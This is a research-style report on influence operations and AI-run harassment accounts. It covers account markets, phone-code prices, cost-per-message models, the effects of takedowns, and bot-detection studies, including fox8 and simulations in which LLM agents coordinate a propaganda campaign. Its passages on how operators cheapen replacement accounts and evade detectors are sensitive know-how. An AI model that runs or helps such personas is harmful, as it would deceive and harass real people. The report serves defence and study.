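Spamouflage, the network that Twitter linked to the attacks on Jiayang Fan, has been coming back for years. *Return of the (Spamouflage) Dragon* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) described its reappearance in early 2020. In April 2026, DFRLab found it targeting elections to the Tibetan parliament-in-exile. That June and July, according to Graphika's *Save the Date for Spamouflage*, its accounts on Facebook and X circulated altered flyers for events organised by human rights, Tibetan and Uyghur groups. Graphika, which studies influence operations, believes the aim was to disrupt the events or keep people away.

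The removals may have had some effect even though the network survived. DFRLab describes the Tibetan campaign as increasingly sophisticated but limited in reach, and it might have built a real following if no accounts had been removed. Still, the network has been a problem for the activists it targets for most of a decade.

Part of the explanation may be that Spamouflage can buy accounts. Fulde-Hardy (2026), in *#PuppetMaster*, traced some of its Facebook accounts to a business that sells them. Graphika explains that the investigation began with 68 accounts and channels that shared the same AI-generated video over two days in April, and that three accounts that commented carried the seller's logo. Buying accounts costs money but lets the network return sooner. It also creates a weakness, because a supplier may leave similar traces on the accounts it sells to other customers.

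Doppelganger, a Russian operation, imitates the websites of newspapers and government bodies and uses fake accounts to spread links to the imitations. In 2023 Meta called it the "largest and most aggressively persistent" Russian operation it had seen since 2017. WQCS (2023) reported that within a year Meta had removed thousands of the operation's accounts and pages and blocked more than 2,000 of its domains, and that few real users engaged with it. In 2024, according to CyberScoop, Meta said the operation had changed tactics to avoid discovery but still had little impact.

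On X, Doppelganger's operators treated accounts as disposable. Alliance4Europe's *Fool Me Once* counted 1,366 accounts that published a total of 1,366 posts in June 2024. Other accounts then spread these posts in replies to unrelated people. Euronews (2024) reported that September that Doppelganger's posts on X had received 4.6 million views, or roughly 2,000 each.

Those figures probably overstate Doppelganger's real audience. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) describes a post from January 2025 with over 1,000 reposts but only about 8,000 views. That ratio suggests that many of the reposts came from the network itself. X later removed most of the bot-like accounts involved. Even so, Doppelganger posted in replies, so a lack of followers did not stop it as it had stopped returning IS supporters.

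Law enforcement can sometimes target the infrastructure behind the accounts. In July 2024 the Justice Department seized two domain names linked to the Russian bot farm whose accounts it had searched, and X suspended the remaining accounts. The department announced the action the same day, so its announcement contains no evidence of how quickly the operators rebuilt.

### Removing the busiest accounts

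If a few accounts do most of the damage, a platform might not need to find the whole network. Elmas and colleagues simulated this with their Twitter data. They took the 191 posts that at least five members of the same group had reposted and used a language model to look for misleading ones. One of the researchers checked the 12 posts it flagged, which 178 accounts had reposted a total of 237 times.

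Removing the nine accounts that most often reposted the misleading posts (5% of the accounts involved) would have prevented 18.6% of the reposts and left five of the 12 posts with no coordinated support. Removing the top 30 accounts would have prevented 37.1% of the reposts, but still only five posts would have lost all their coordinated support.

The early gain came almost entirely from removing one group of eight accounts. Each had reposted the same five posts, which falsely claimed that Al Jazeera had staged footage of dead bodies. Most of the other accounts had reposted only one misleading post, so removing any one of them achieved little.

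The result also depends on knowing which posts are misleading. When Elmas and colleagues instead ranked accounts by how often they reposted any of the 191 posts, removing the busiest accounts prevented far fewer misleading reposts and silenced none of the 12 posts. Those accounts mostly spread advocacy. Toxicity scores would not have helped either, because the group behind the Al Jazeera claim was less toxic than ordinary users.

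This requirement is easier to meet in a harassment case, since the target can tell the platform which messages are abusive. But the simulation assumes that nobody replaces the removed accounts, as the researchers acknowledge. Its result also depends on some accounts being much busier than others, which an operator can prevent by spreading messages evenly. If 200 accounts each send a target three messages, removing 5% of the accounts prevents only 5% of the abuse.

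### X's purges in 2026

In July 2026 X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to post replies. Nikita Bier, its head of product, said most were trying to build an audience with posts about AI so that technology companies would pay them for promotion. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* also reports that, according to Bier, one spammer changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. Bier said X responds in 12 to 18 hours, while the old Twitter took months.

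Forty changes in six months is about one every four or five days. Bier did not say how much of that time the spammer spent posting and how much looking for a new method. Even a 12-hour response from X is slow for someone under attack, who would receive 144 hostile replies in that time at a rate of one every five minutes.

On 27 August, X announced a larger discovery, a bot farm of roughly 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, according to *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026). Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, then searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts and at least 59 accounts with no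 engagement.

All the posts dated from January, and each account had posted only two or three times before X suspended it, so X had probably removed the accounts months before it announced doing so. Suspending accounts after so few posts almost completely contains propaganda, but the accounts that attacked Vicky Xu harmed her with about as few messages each.

X did not name the accounts or explain what the other 199,800 or so had been doing. It also did not say how long the accounts had lasted or how many the operators had since replaced. The total is hard to interpret without that information. Zhang (2026), in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, notes that Twitter disclosed a China-linked spam network of about the same size in 2019. In January 2026 Bier had said that the Chinese government held 5 to 10 million accounts that predated X's stricter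 sign-up rules. If that estimate is right, the bot farm was equal in size to 2% to 4% of those accounts.

Faster removal also means acting on less evidence. In February, Bier warned that X might suspend accounts that no human was operating by hand, along with any associated accounts. In March, many users complained that X had suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors" when they had only liked, reposted or browsed. Some said X had rejected their appeals within seconds. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Bier blamed a bug in a new spam filter, which had wrongly flagged accounts for about 12 hours, and said X had reinstated 99% of those affected. The report does not give the number of accounts affected, so it is unclear how many had not been reinstated.

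Mistaken suspensions harm real users more than correct ones harm the operators of disposable accounts, because a person can lose years of posts and contacts while an operator loses a day-old account. One of the people complaining in March said that an account with 249,000 followers had been suspended for more than four months. A wrongly suspended harassment victim would also lose a way to answer the attackers.

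### Followers and repetition

The damage to IS supporters came mainly from losing followers faster than they could regain them. The same should apply to any AI persona whose value comes from its audience. VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* summarises a study by Two Six Technologies in which a typical fake account received one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. An average of 15 pro-Russian accounts a year did far better, with tens of thousands of followers and 17 to 22 engagements per post. Removing an account like that would hurt a campaign that spreads a false accusation or recruits real people against a target, but not one that relies on hostile replies.

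Most of the detection results depend on repetition. Elmas and colleagues found groups that reposted the same people's posts or pasted the same text, and Linvill found the accounts on X through a single obscure hashtag. The Wikipedia classifier relied on familiar pages and phrasing. A language model can remove much of that repetition. Wikipedia's more successful evaders changed their behavior by hand, and their accounts lasted longer.

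The messages in a harassment campaign may all look different, but they have to reach the same person, so a platform can still notice when dozens of new accounts start replying to one user. It could delay or hide those replies without first proving who runs the accounts. Real people also reply in large numbers to someone in the news, and this rule would catch some of them. Still, a delayed reply harms a genuine critic much less than a wrongful suspension does.

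## What a replacement account costs, and what raises the price

An operator who wants to continue after a takedown needs new accounts, so the price of those accounts is the minimum cost of returning. Most large platforms text a code to a new user's phone number to confirm that a person is signing up, but sellers openly offer codes to anyone who wants accounts in bulk. Some sellers keep thousands of SIM cards, while others use the kind of virtual numbers that phone companies supply to businesses.

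### The price of a phone code

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, Science, 2025) analyses these prices from July 2024 to July 2025. It uses the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks more than 500 platforms in almost every country. To build the index, the researchers found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. Software collects prices and stock levels from four of these at a time, with others in reserve. According to the index's *Methodology*, the averages give more weight to prices at which sellers have more codes available.

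The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year:

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one code |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Britain | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. These prices protect people in Japan less than they appear to, because an operator can open an Instagram account with a British number and use it against someone in Tokyo. Most users will never know which country's number was used.

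Unlike X, Facebook and Instagram accounts, WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to a visible phone number, which shows its country of origin. Verification codes for WhatsApp and Telegram averaged $1.02 and $0.89 worldwide, compared with $0.10 for X and Instagram. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, probably because influence operations needed local numbers. The researchers found no such link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

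Buying a code doesn't guarantee a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. Much of the difference arose because platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. If buyers had to pay for failed codes, a $0.26 code would cost about $1.24 per working account at a 21% success rate and $0.29 at 90%. State agencies may not pay these prices. Anton Dek, one of the index's creators, says they often rely on their own infrastructure, though he suspects they outsource some of the work to smaller sellers.

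Buyers can also get ready-made accounts instead of registering new ones. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the NATO StratCom COE study of how much fake engagement platforms remove, compared the average prices of such accounts in three markets. It also checked how many of the accounts that delivered the purchased engagement were gone five weeks later. The last column below divides the price by the share that survived.

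| Platform | Price of a finished account (euro cents) | Accounts gone after five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 8 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 15 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 26 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | about 1,800 |

The 82% for X is higher than the "about half" in the study's summary, which combines accounts and interactions. The last column is rough, because the accounts that delivered the engagement may have differed from those whose prices the researchers compared. Still, it shows that list prices can be misleading. An account on X costs less than a fifth as much as one on TikTok, but an operator who needs accounts to last five weeks would pay about the same on either, while a harasser who needs an account for one evening pays only the list price.

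Finished accounts became more expensive on every platform between 2024 and 2025. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret higher prices partly as a sign that platforms have become better at blocking fake accounts. This is plausible, and the average share of accounts removed rose from 13% to 50% over the same period. But prices also rise with demand, as they seem to do before elections, so a higher price doesn't prove that a platform's checks are working.

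### Accounts with followers

An established account costs far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) covers 38,253 offers collected from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $298 on Instagram, $755 on TikTok, $759 on YouTube, $17 on X and $14 on Facebook. The Instagram figure is more than a thousand times the average price of an American phone code.

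The low median prices for X and Facebook may reflect a large number of new or empty accounts. Only 40% of all the offers stated a follower count. Among those, the median was about 27,000 followers on Instagram, 3,100 on X and 76,000 on Facebook, and it seems unlikely that many people would sell an account with 76,000 followers for $14.

Asking prices are a poor guide to what buyers pay. Beluri and colleagues found 345 accounts priced above $20,000, which made up more than half the total value of all the offers. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of one marketplace, counted offers totaling $366.7 million, but the site disclosed the amounts of only 1,590 sales, totaling $1.16 million. Other sales take place privately, so the true sales total is certainly higher. The disclosed sales averaged about $730, which suggests that some buyers pay hundreds of dollars for an account.

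Buyers also risk losing the account. Of the 11,457 advertised accounts that Beluri and colleagues could look up, about 20% were later inactive, including nearly half of those on Instagram and TikTok. The researchers attribute this to the platforms removing accounts, although some owners may have deleted or renamed theirs.

When a platform removes an established AI persona, its operator can therefore lose several hundred dollars or months of work. Someone who only sends hostile replies can avoid that risk by using cheap accounts. A $298 account would have to send about 23,000 messages to match the cost per message of a $0.26 account that sends 20.

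### The cost of each message

How much a takedown adds to the cost of harassment depends on how many messages each account sends before the platform removes it. The following example is only an illustration. Let *t* be the cost of writing one message, *a* the cost of an account, and *n* the number of messages the account sends before its removal. Each message then costs:

*t* + *a*/*n*

Suppose an account costs $0.26, the average price of an American verification code, and the platform halves account lifetimes from 20 messages to 10. If a person earning $12 an hour writes one message a minute, the cost of writing each message, *t*, is $0.20. For a language model, suppose *t* is $0.001.

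| Who writes | Cost per message when *n* = 20 | Cost per message when *n* = 10 | Increase | Extra cost of 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paid person (*t* = $0.20) | $0.213 | $0.226 | 6% | $13 |
| A language model (*t* = $0.001) | $0.014 | $0.027 | 93% | $13 |

Halving *n* doubles what the operator spends on accounts and leaves the cost of writing unchanged. The total therefore rises by the percentage originally spent on accounts, which was 6% with a paid writer and 93% with a language model, because the model's text is almost free. But the increase is $13 in both cases. Even after it, the operator with a model pays $27 for 1,000 messages that would have cost $213 with a paid writer and slower removal.

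Accounts for real campaigns would be similarly cheap. The 199 accounts that ASPI counted in the October 2022 attacks on Vicky Xu would cost about $52 at $0.26 each. The 45 core members in the earlier Kiwi Farms example could buy phone codes for the roughly 190 new accounts they needed each day for about $49 a day, or a little over a dollar per member.

Prices for fake comments suggest that these sums are not too low. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for 17,442 comments on advertisements they had placed, about 0.7 euro cents per comment with the accounts included. The average was brought down by sellers on Instagram, who delivered more than three times the expected number. Such comments needn't be tailored to a particular victim, but a language model can tailor them for little more.

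A platform can do better by raising the price of an account (*a*) and lowering the number of messages each account sends (*n*) together. If accounts cost $4.93, as Japanese codes do, and each sent only three messages, 1,000 messages would cost about $1,640. At the American price and the same lifetime, they would cost $88. An operator sending 1,000 messages a day would spend roughly $600,000 a year at the Japanese price and $32,000 at the American price. The larger sum would stop almost any private harasser, but it might not stop a state that already pays a roomful of police officers to do the same work.

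The formula leaves out software, internet connections and the operator's time. It also treats the three quantities as independent, but more convincing text may help an account last longer, and an operator can send fewer messages from each account to avoid notice. Spreading 1,000 messages over 1,000 accounts at $0.26 each would cost about $261, which is still cheap for a campaign that would be very hard to stop by suspending accounts.

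### One phone number for several accounts

The operator may pay even less than the price of a code suggests, because one phone number can often verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, worked out how much this lowers the cost of a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants in a system that counts identities. They compare two ways of obtaining *g* accounts:

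- If every account needs its own resource, the cost is *g*(*K* + *c*).
- If accounts can share a resource, the cost is *K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*.

*K* is the price of one resource, such as a phone number, and *m* is the largest number of accounts it can support. The remaining cost, *c*, applies to every account and covers items such as an email address and a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a site uses to keep out automated visitors. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number, because resources such as SIM cards are only sold whole.

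In one example, a phone number costs $0.14 and supports five accounts, and the other costs come to $0.0057 per account. Sixty accounts would cost $8.74 with separate numbers, but only $2.02 if the operator shares 12 numbers among them. A platform that assumed one number per account would overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of 4.3. If a SIM card that supports five accounts costs $0.42, and a code for a single account still costs $0.14, sharing reduces the total to $5.38 and the platform would overestimate by a factor of 1.6.

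These prices date from 2013 and 2014 and come from *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, a ten-month study of Google accounts by Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014), who bought 4,695 accounts. In that study, 58% of abusive accounts belonged to groups of at least five that shared a number, so Maleki and colleagues assume that a number supports five accounts, though the actual limit may have been higher. When they used the Cambridge averages for American and British codes and kept the other old figures, the overestimate ranged from 1.18 to 4.32 times. They present the results as a demonstration of the method, and the range is too wide to treat any single figure as the discount that operators get today.

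There are signs of sharing in the market, though. In the older study, the cheapest phone-verified accounts sold for $0.085, less than the $0.146 it would have cost to verify each one separately. A similar gap seems to exist now, since a finished Instagram account sells for less than one euro cent while a code for one averages $0.10. Sharing could explain the gap, but so could hacked or recycled accounts, or sellers who get their codes for less than the public pays.

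The model covers sharing on a single platform. Dek says one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a seller can recover the card's price from the most popular ones and sell codes for the rest cheaply. This helps an operator whose personas attack someone on several sites at once. Limiting accounts per phone number would not prevent this reuse, because the phone number would be used only once on each platform.

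Maleki and colleagues also leave out time. They compare the cost of accounts that exist together and do not consider what happens when an operator has to replace them. That is a serious omission for anyone interested in takedowns, but it is easy to extend their first example as an illustration. Suppose an operator has to obtain 60 accounts ten times because the platform keeps removing them:

| What the operator needs after each takedown | Total cost of ten sets of 60 accounts |
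|---|---|
| A new number for every account | $87 |
| A new number for every five accounts | $20 |
| No new numbers, because the old ones still work | $5 |

In the last case, the operator pays for 12 numbers once and then about half a cent per account. The platform's estimate would then be 17 times too high, well above the original model's maximum of five times. Blocking the numbers of banned accounts would raise the operator's cost from $5 to $20. It would also occasionally block an innocent person, because phone companies reassign old numbers.

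If one account attracts attention, the platform can look up the other four that used the same number and remove them too. An operator can avoid this only by paying for a separate number for each account.

### Making phone numbers cost more

Raising the price of a resource can hurt ordinary users without affecting an attacker. Maleki and colleagues compared how several measures affect an attacker who needs 60 accounts and an ordinary user who needs one. In this example, a SIM card that supports five accounts costs $0.42 and a code for one account costs $0.14, so the attacker buys SIM cards and the ordinary user buys a code.

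| Measure | Extra cost to the attacker | Extra cost to the ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Codes cost $0.01 more | None | $0.01 |
| SIM cards cost $0.01 more | $0.12 | None |
| Every account costs $0.01 more | $0.60 | $0.01 |
| At most four accounts per number | $1.26 | None |
| At most three accounts per number | $3.36 | None |

A limit of three accounts completely removes the benefit of sharing, but at current American code prices the limit would have to be one. That would inconvenience relatives who share a phone and people who keep separate private and professional accounts, and the model doesn't include this inconvenience. The gain is also modest, since under the limit of three the attacker pays $8.74 for 60 accounts, or less than 15 cents each.

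Platforms can also refuse the cheapest kinds of phone number. The 2014 study found that people registering fake Google accounts relied heavily on free internet phone services. During that time, prices for phone-verified accounts fell by 30% to 40%. They recovered after Google began penalising registrations from the most abused services. This shows that a platform can influence the market, although prices recovered by only a few cents per account. Phone checks in general have had a larger effect. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, the slides from the same research, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues put the price of phone-verified accounts at 10 to 100 times that of accounts without a phone check.

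Governments can make SIM cards harder to obtain. The Cambridge researchers argue that regulating SIM cards would discourage manipulation. The contrast between Japan and Britain is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since the two countries differ in many other ways. In April 2025 Britain was the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of cards that produce codes in bulk. The index may eventually show whether the law raises British prices.

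Even if a national law curbs sales of local phone numbers, operators can buy numbers from other countries. After Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, but sellers based in Russia continued to offer foreign ones. National laws can raise the price of attacking someone on X or Instagram only if nearly every country adopts them or the platforms treat cheap foreign numbers with more suspicion. The second option would burden ordinary users in countries where phone numbers are cheap.

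### Showing where an account operates

A cheap foreign account is less useful if everyone can see that it is foreign. On 22 November 2025, X began to show the country or region from which each account seems to operate, based on its internet addresses. The account's profile page also shows how many times its username has changed, and warns if the location may be inaccurate because of a virtual private network (VPN), which can hide where a user is.

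Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, measured the effect on 8,200 accounts that had claimed to be in the United States and expressed an interest in American politics. Half of them operated from elsewhere. The researchers collected 1.3 million posts and 3.6 million replies from seven weeks before the change to 14 weeks after it, and used difference-in-differences to compare accounts with false location claims to those with accurate ones.

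Accounts with mismatched locations posted 13.1% less than they otherwise would have. The drop was 29% among accounts in Africa and 24% among those in Asia, while accounts in Europe showed no significant change. This suggests that deception explains more of the drop than emigration does, because Americans are more likely to have moved to Europe than to Africa or Asia. Accounts that paid for X's subscription posted only 4% less.

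Replies are more relevant to harassment. Chuai and colleagues compared the four weeks before the change with the four weeks after and found that the mismatched accounts sent 10% fewer replies to people in the United States and about 17% fewer toxic ones. Their replies to people elsewhere did not change significantly. Few other results in the research on platform measures concern messages directed at other people, but the study does not identify targets of organised campaigns or show how much less abuse any of them received.

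The effect on AI-run harassment is likely to be smaller. Before the change, the mismatched accounts posted more about cryptocurrency than the others, shared more apparent scams, and wrote less toxic posts. The fall was larger among those that posted most about cryptocurrency, which fits the idea that a false location had helped them make money. Someone who sends abuse for reasons other than money does not lose income when a victim learns that an account is in Lagos or Hanoi. A new account with a default name and no stated location also makes no false claim for X to expose.

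Like the research on bans, the study tracks accounts, so an operator who switched to a new account would appear to have posted less. Suspensions may also explain a little of the fall in posting. By the time the researchers checked, X had suspended 3.0% of the mismatched accounts and 0.3% of the others, but the researchers could not tell when. They think the suspensions were too few to affect the main result much.

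An operator could respond to location labels by making an account appear to be in the country it claims. Many of the sellers that the Cambridge researchers studied already help customers get round the labels. Faking the location adds to the cost of each account, which may be the labels' most useful effect, since it removes some of the advantage of buying wherever accounts are cheapest.

Other users' average engagement with each post from the mismatched accounts did not change, perhaps because people rarely open a profile before they reply or repost. A label beside every post would be harder to miss, but wrong labels would then do more damage. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as travel, emigration or using a VPN for privacy, and Chuai and colleagues advise platforms to treat it as a reason for caution, not grounds for punishment.

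Research on Chinese platforms, which are legally required to display users' locations, has found mixed side effects. Chuai and colleagues cite experiments on three platforms in which the display reduced bullying, and a study of Weibo in which it increased abuse of people based on where they lived. Another study found that users became less negative towards government accounts and more negative towards others. If that result holds more widely, showing locations may deter people from criticising the authorities more than from attacking each other.

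### Identity checks and anonymous critics

The strictest way to raise the price is to require proof of identity. An operator who must present a different person's documents for each account can no longer buy a replacement for a few cents. *AI-driven disinformation*, a policy paper, recommends such checks for political advertisers and accounts with a wide reach, while acknowledging that they reduce privacy and anonymity. Limiting the checks to those accounts would spare most ordinary users, but it would also miss nearly every account in a barrage of hostile replies, because those accounts have almost no reach.

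To stop a barrage, a platform would have to check at least everyone who wants to reply to strangers. Even then, the protection would be only as strong as the weakest proof it accepted. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a test of age checks on adult websites in Europe, warns that people can cheaply produce many reusable verified accounts where sites accept temporary email addresses, virtual phone numbers or shared payment cards.

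Many targets of organised harassment are among the people most at risk from universal identity checks. A dissident may need an anonymous account because the government behind the abuse could imprison her or question her relatives. If a platform holds a copy of her passport, her safety depends on the platform's security, the honesty of its staff and the courts of every country where it does business. The harassers may also work for the authority that issues passports, and a police force that needs 500 identities can create them or borrow them from its employees. Against harassers with state backing, identity checks could do more to silence the target than to stop the attack.

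Proof of personhood is meant to avoid this problem by establishing that an account belongs to a real person who has not already claimed one, ideally without recording who the person is. Maleki and colleagues mention "pseudonym parties" as an example. In the basic version, people gather in many places at the same time and each receives one credential, which need not carry a name. Because the gatherings are simultaneous, nobody can collect two. A platform that allowed one account per credential would force an operator with 500 personas to find 500 people.

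The case for issuing credentials in person is much stronger now that a language model can do the writing. Text, phone numbers and profile pictures are all cheap to produce, but a person's physical presence is one of the few things software cannot supply. In-person credentials would also make bans more effective than they are now. An operator could still rent credentials from people who had no use for them, but the price would have to be high enough to persuade someone to give up their own account. Nobody knows what that price would be. In a poor country it might be a few dollars, which is still many times the price of a phone code.

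The same permanence would make mistakes much more serious. When X's faulty spam filter suspended real users in March 2026, those who could not get their accounts back could open new ones. With one credential per person, they would have been shut out. In some countries, dissidents would also put themselves in danger by going to a gathering where officials or informers can see who attends. A dissident who writes under her own name could not also keep an anonymous account on the same platform.

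A platform could avoid some of these drawbacks by making the proof optional for people who post and letting recipients decide whether to rely on it. Anyone could still open an anonymous account and publish, but someone under attack could hide replies from accounts without a credential. The operator's cheap accounts would then no longer reach the target's notifications. Anonymous critics without a credential couldn't reach that person either, although they could still address everyone else. Other people would still see false accusations or a published home address.

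## Simulations and detection tests of AI personas

Phone checks and identity requirements apply to every new account, but a platform can only remove accounts that it has identified. In most of the studies of human communities, the targets were easy to identify. The members of r/fatpeoplehate shared a forum, and Kiwi Farms was a Cloudflare customer. AI personas don't need a shared forum, so a platform has to work out which accounts belong together before it can remove them.

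Some of the earlier findings apply here only if the platform identifies nearly all of an operator's personas. Facebook's removal of the leaders of hate organisations may have worked because no surviving account could direct followers to the replacements. If a platform finds only half of an operator's personas, the other half can still direct followers to new accounts or keep sending abuse.

Researchers have often built such lists by looking for repeated wording, which a language model can remove. It can't remove other signals, such as a shared device or phone number, the accounts' age, or their common aim. Detection tests give some idea of how well these signals can make up for the loss of repeated text.

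### The fox8 botnet

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) identified fox8, an early botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. The accounts promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites and posted harmful comments. The botnet was discovered because some of its tweets accidentally revealed that a language model had written them.

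Software for detecting machine-written text could not distinguish these accounts from human ones. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the Observatory on Social Media's summary of the study, reports that the accounts' coordination was easier to see because they followed each other in a dense network and exchanged replies and retweets.

Fox8 is poor evidence about careful operators, because a search for posts that accidentally reveal AI authorship finds only operators who make that mistake. They may also have been careless about linking their accounts. The text detectors' failure is more informative, because detectors that could not recognise this botnet were unlikely to do better against a more careful one.

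### Ten AI agents with a common goal

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) tested how much instruction AI agents need to work together. The team, mostly at the University of Southern California, filled a simulated X with 50 agents run by the language model Llama 3.3. Ten were influence agents, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

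The researchers compared three conditions, running each three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the influence agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and each proposed three tactics. Another agent then compiled a list of five tactics from these proposals for all of them to follow.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
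|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of influence agents' reshares that went to each other's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of the group's original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in the posts that members reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reshares by ordinary agents per influence post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |
| Comments by ordinary agents per influence post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | – |

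On several measures, naming the teammates raised coordination about as much as the strategy sessions did. Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can coordinate without explicit guidelines if they know who is on their side. But according to their appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also contained "explicit instructions for coordination", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the names from that of the instructions. The first condition is better evidence that agents can coordinate without instructions, because agents given only a shared goal still directed 82% of their reshares to each other.

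This behaviour would also make a network easier to find. The influence agents' posts resembled each other far more than ordinary agents' posts did, and the overlap in what they reshared was about three times as high. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the researchers advise platforms to focus more on how accounts behave together and less on the content of individual posts. However, the simulated platform had no detector and removed no accounts, so the agents had no reason to hide their connections.

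Ballon also reports that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results. Whether coordination makes a campaign more persuasive is less clear. Ordinary agents reshared more of the coordinated posts but did not comment on them more. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found that, in another population of AI agents, messages from several sources had no reliable advantage over messages from one source when agents saw both equally often. Persuasion matters less for harassment, since extra accounts can deliver more abuse to the target whether or not they persuade anyone.

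### Detectors that judge single accounts

A platform that cannot recognise AI text might still recognise the account that posts it. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BotSim*, tested this with 1,000 simulated Reddit bots controlled by the model GPT-4o mini. They gave the bots posting habits modelled on those of real people and set them to spread disinformation in six news forums. They then added data from 1,907 real users of those forums and measured how often 11 detection methods classified an account correctly. Most methods did worse than on older collections of Twitter bots, as these three examples show:

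| What the method uses | Bots from 2015 | Bots from 2020 | BotSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account statistics (random forest) | 97% | 85% | 76% |
| Text of posts (neural network) | 96% | 71% | 51% |
| Links between users (BotRGCN) | 98% | 87% | 90% |

On the BotSim data, the text-based method in the table was less accurate than always guessing "human", which would have been right about 66% of the time. Qiao and colleagues trained each method separately on labelled accounts from each collection, and the methods still lost accuracy on the new bots. A platform facing an unfamiliar botnet would not have labelled examples to train on.

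The 90% accuracy for the link-based method is too optimistic. The researchers collected the real users' posts beforehand, so no human replied to a bot, and a detector could exploit that. When they altered the data to imitate such replies, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they altered more of it.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, got much better results without using posts. The detector used 24 features, including account age, follower counts, profile completeness, and username structure. Katyal tested it on 2,432 Twitter accounts that reviewers had labelled by hand, 43% of them as bots.

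| Detector | Humans wrongly flagged | Bots missed |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 13.0% | 32.2% |
| Account history only | 3.4% | 11.8% |
| Both | 2.2% | 10.2% |

Katyal then edited the bots' posts to remove common signs of spam, such as excess links and hashtags. The text detector became less accurate, while the account-history detector was unaffected because it doesn't use the posts. The data come from 2017 and 2018, so the study contains no text from a modern language model.

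The low error rates are probably due in part to the choice of accounts. Among the human accounts, 46% were verified, compared with 1% of the bots, and a typical human account had nearly 10,000 followers. Twitter mostly verified well-known people at that time, so the detector was partly separating well-known people from unknown accounts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that random samples can make bot detectors look better than they are, and recommends comparing bots with humans who post equally often. A new user with few followers and an unfinished profile looks much more like a bot than the humans in Katyal's data did.

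The bot accounts were nearly four years old on average, so few can have been throwaways. Checking account age would make day-old bots easier to detect, but it would also flag genuine new users. Katyal acknowledges that operators can buy old accounts, and suggests that detectors should also look for sudden changes in an old account's behaviour.

Account history may be more useful for protecting one person than for screening a whole platform. If 1% of a platform's accounts were bots, a detector with Katyal's error rates would flag nearly four humans for every bot it caught. But if 200 fake accounts and 100 real people replied to someone under attack, the same detector would catch about 176 of the fakes and wrongly flag three or four of the people. In practice it would probably flag more of the people, because some genuine critics have new accounts.

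### Detectors that compare accounts

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested whether detectors could find Telegram campaigns whose posts make the same claim but can differ completely in wording. Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers and forward each other's posts. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels published between March and August 2025, a period that included fighting in Gaza and a war between Israel and Iran. They then added fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, with posts written by a language model. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels belonged to them.

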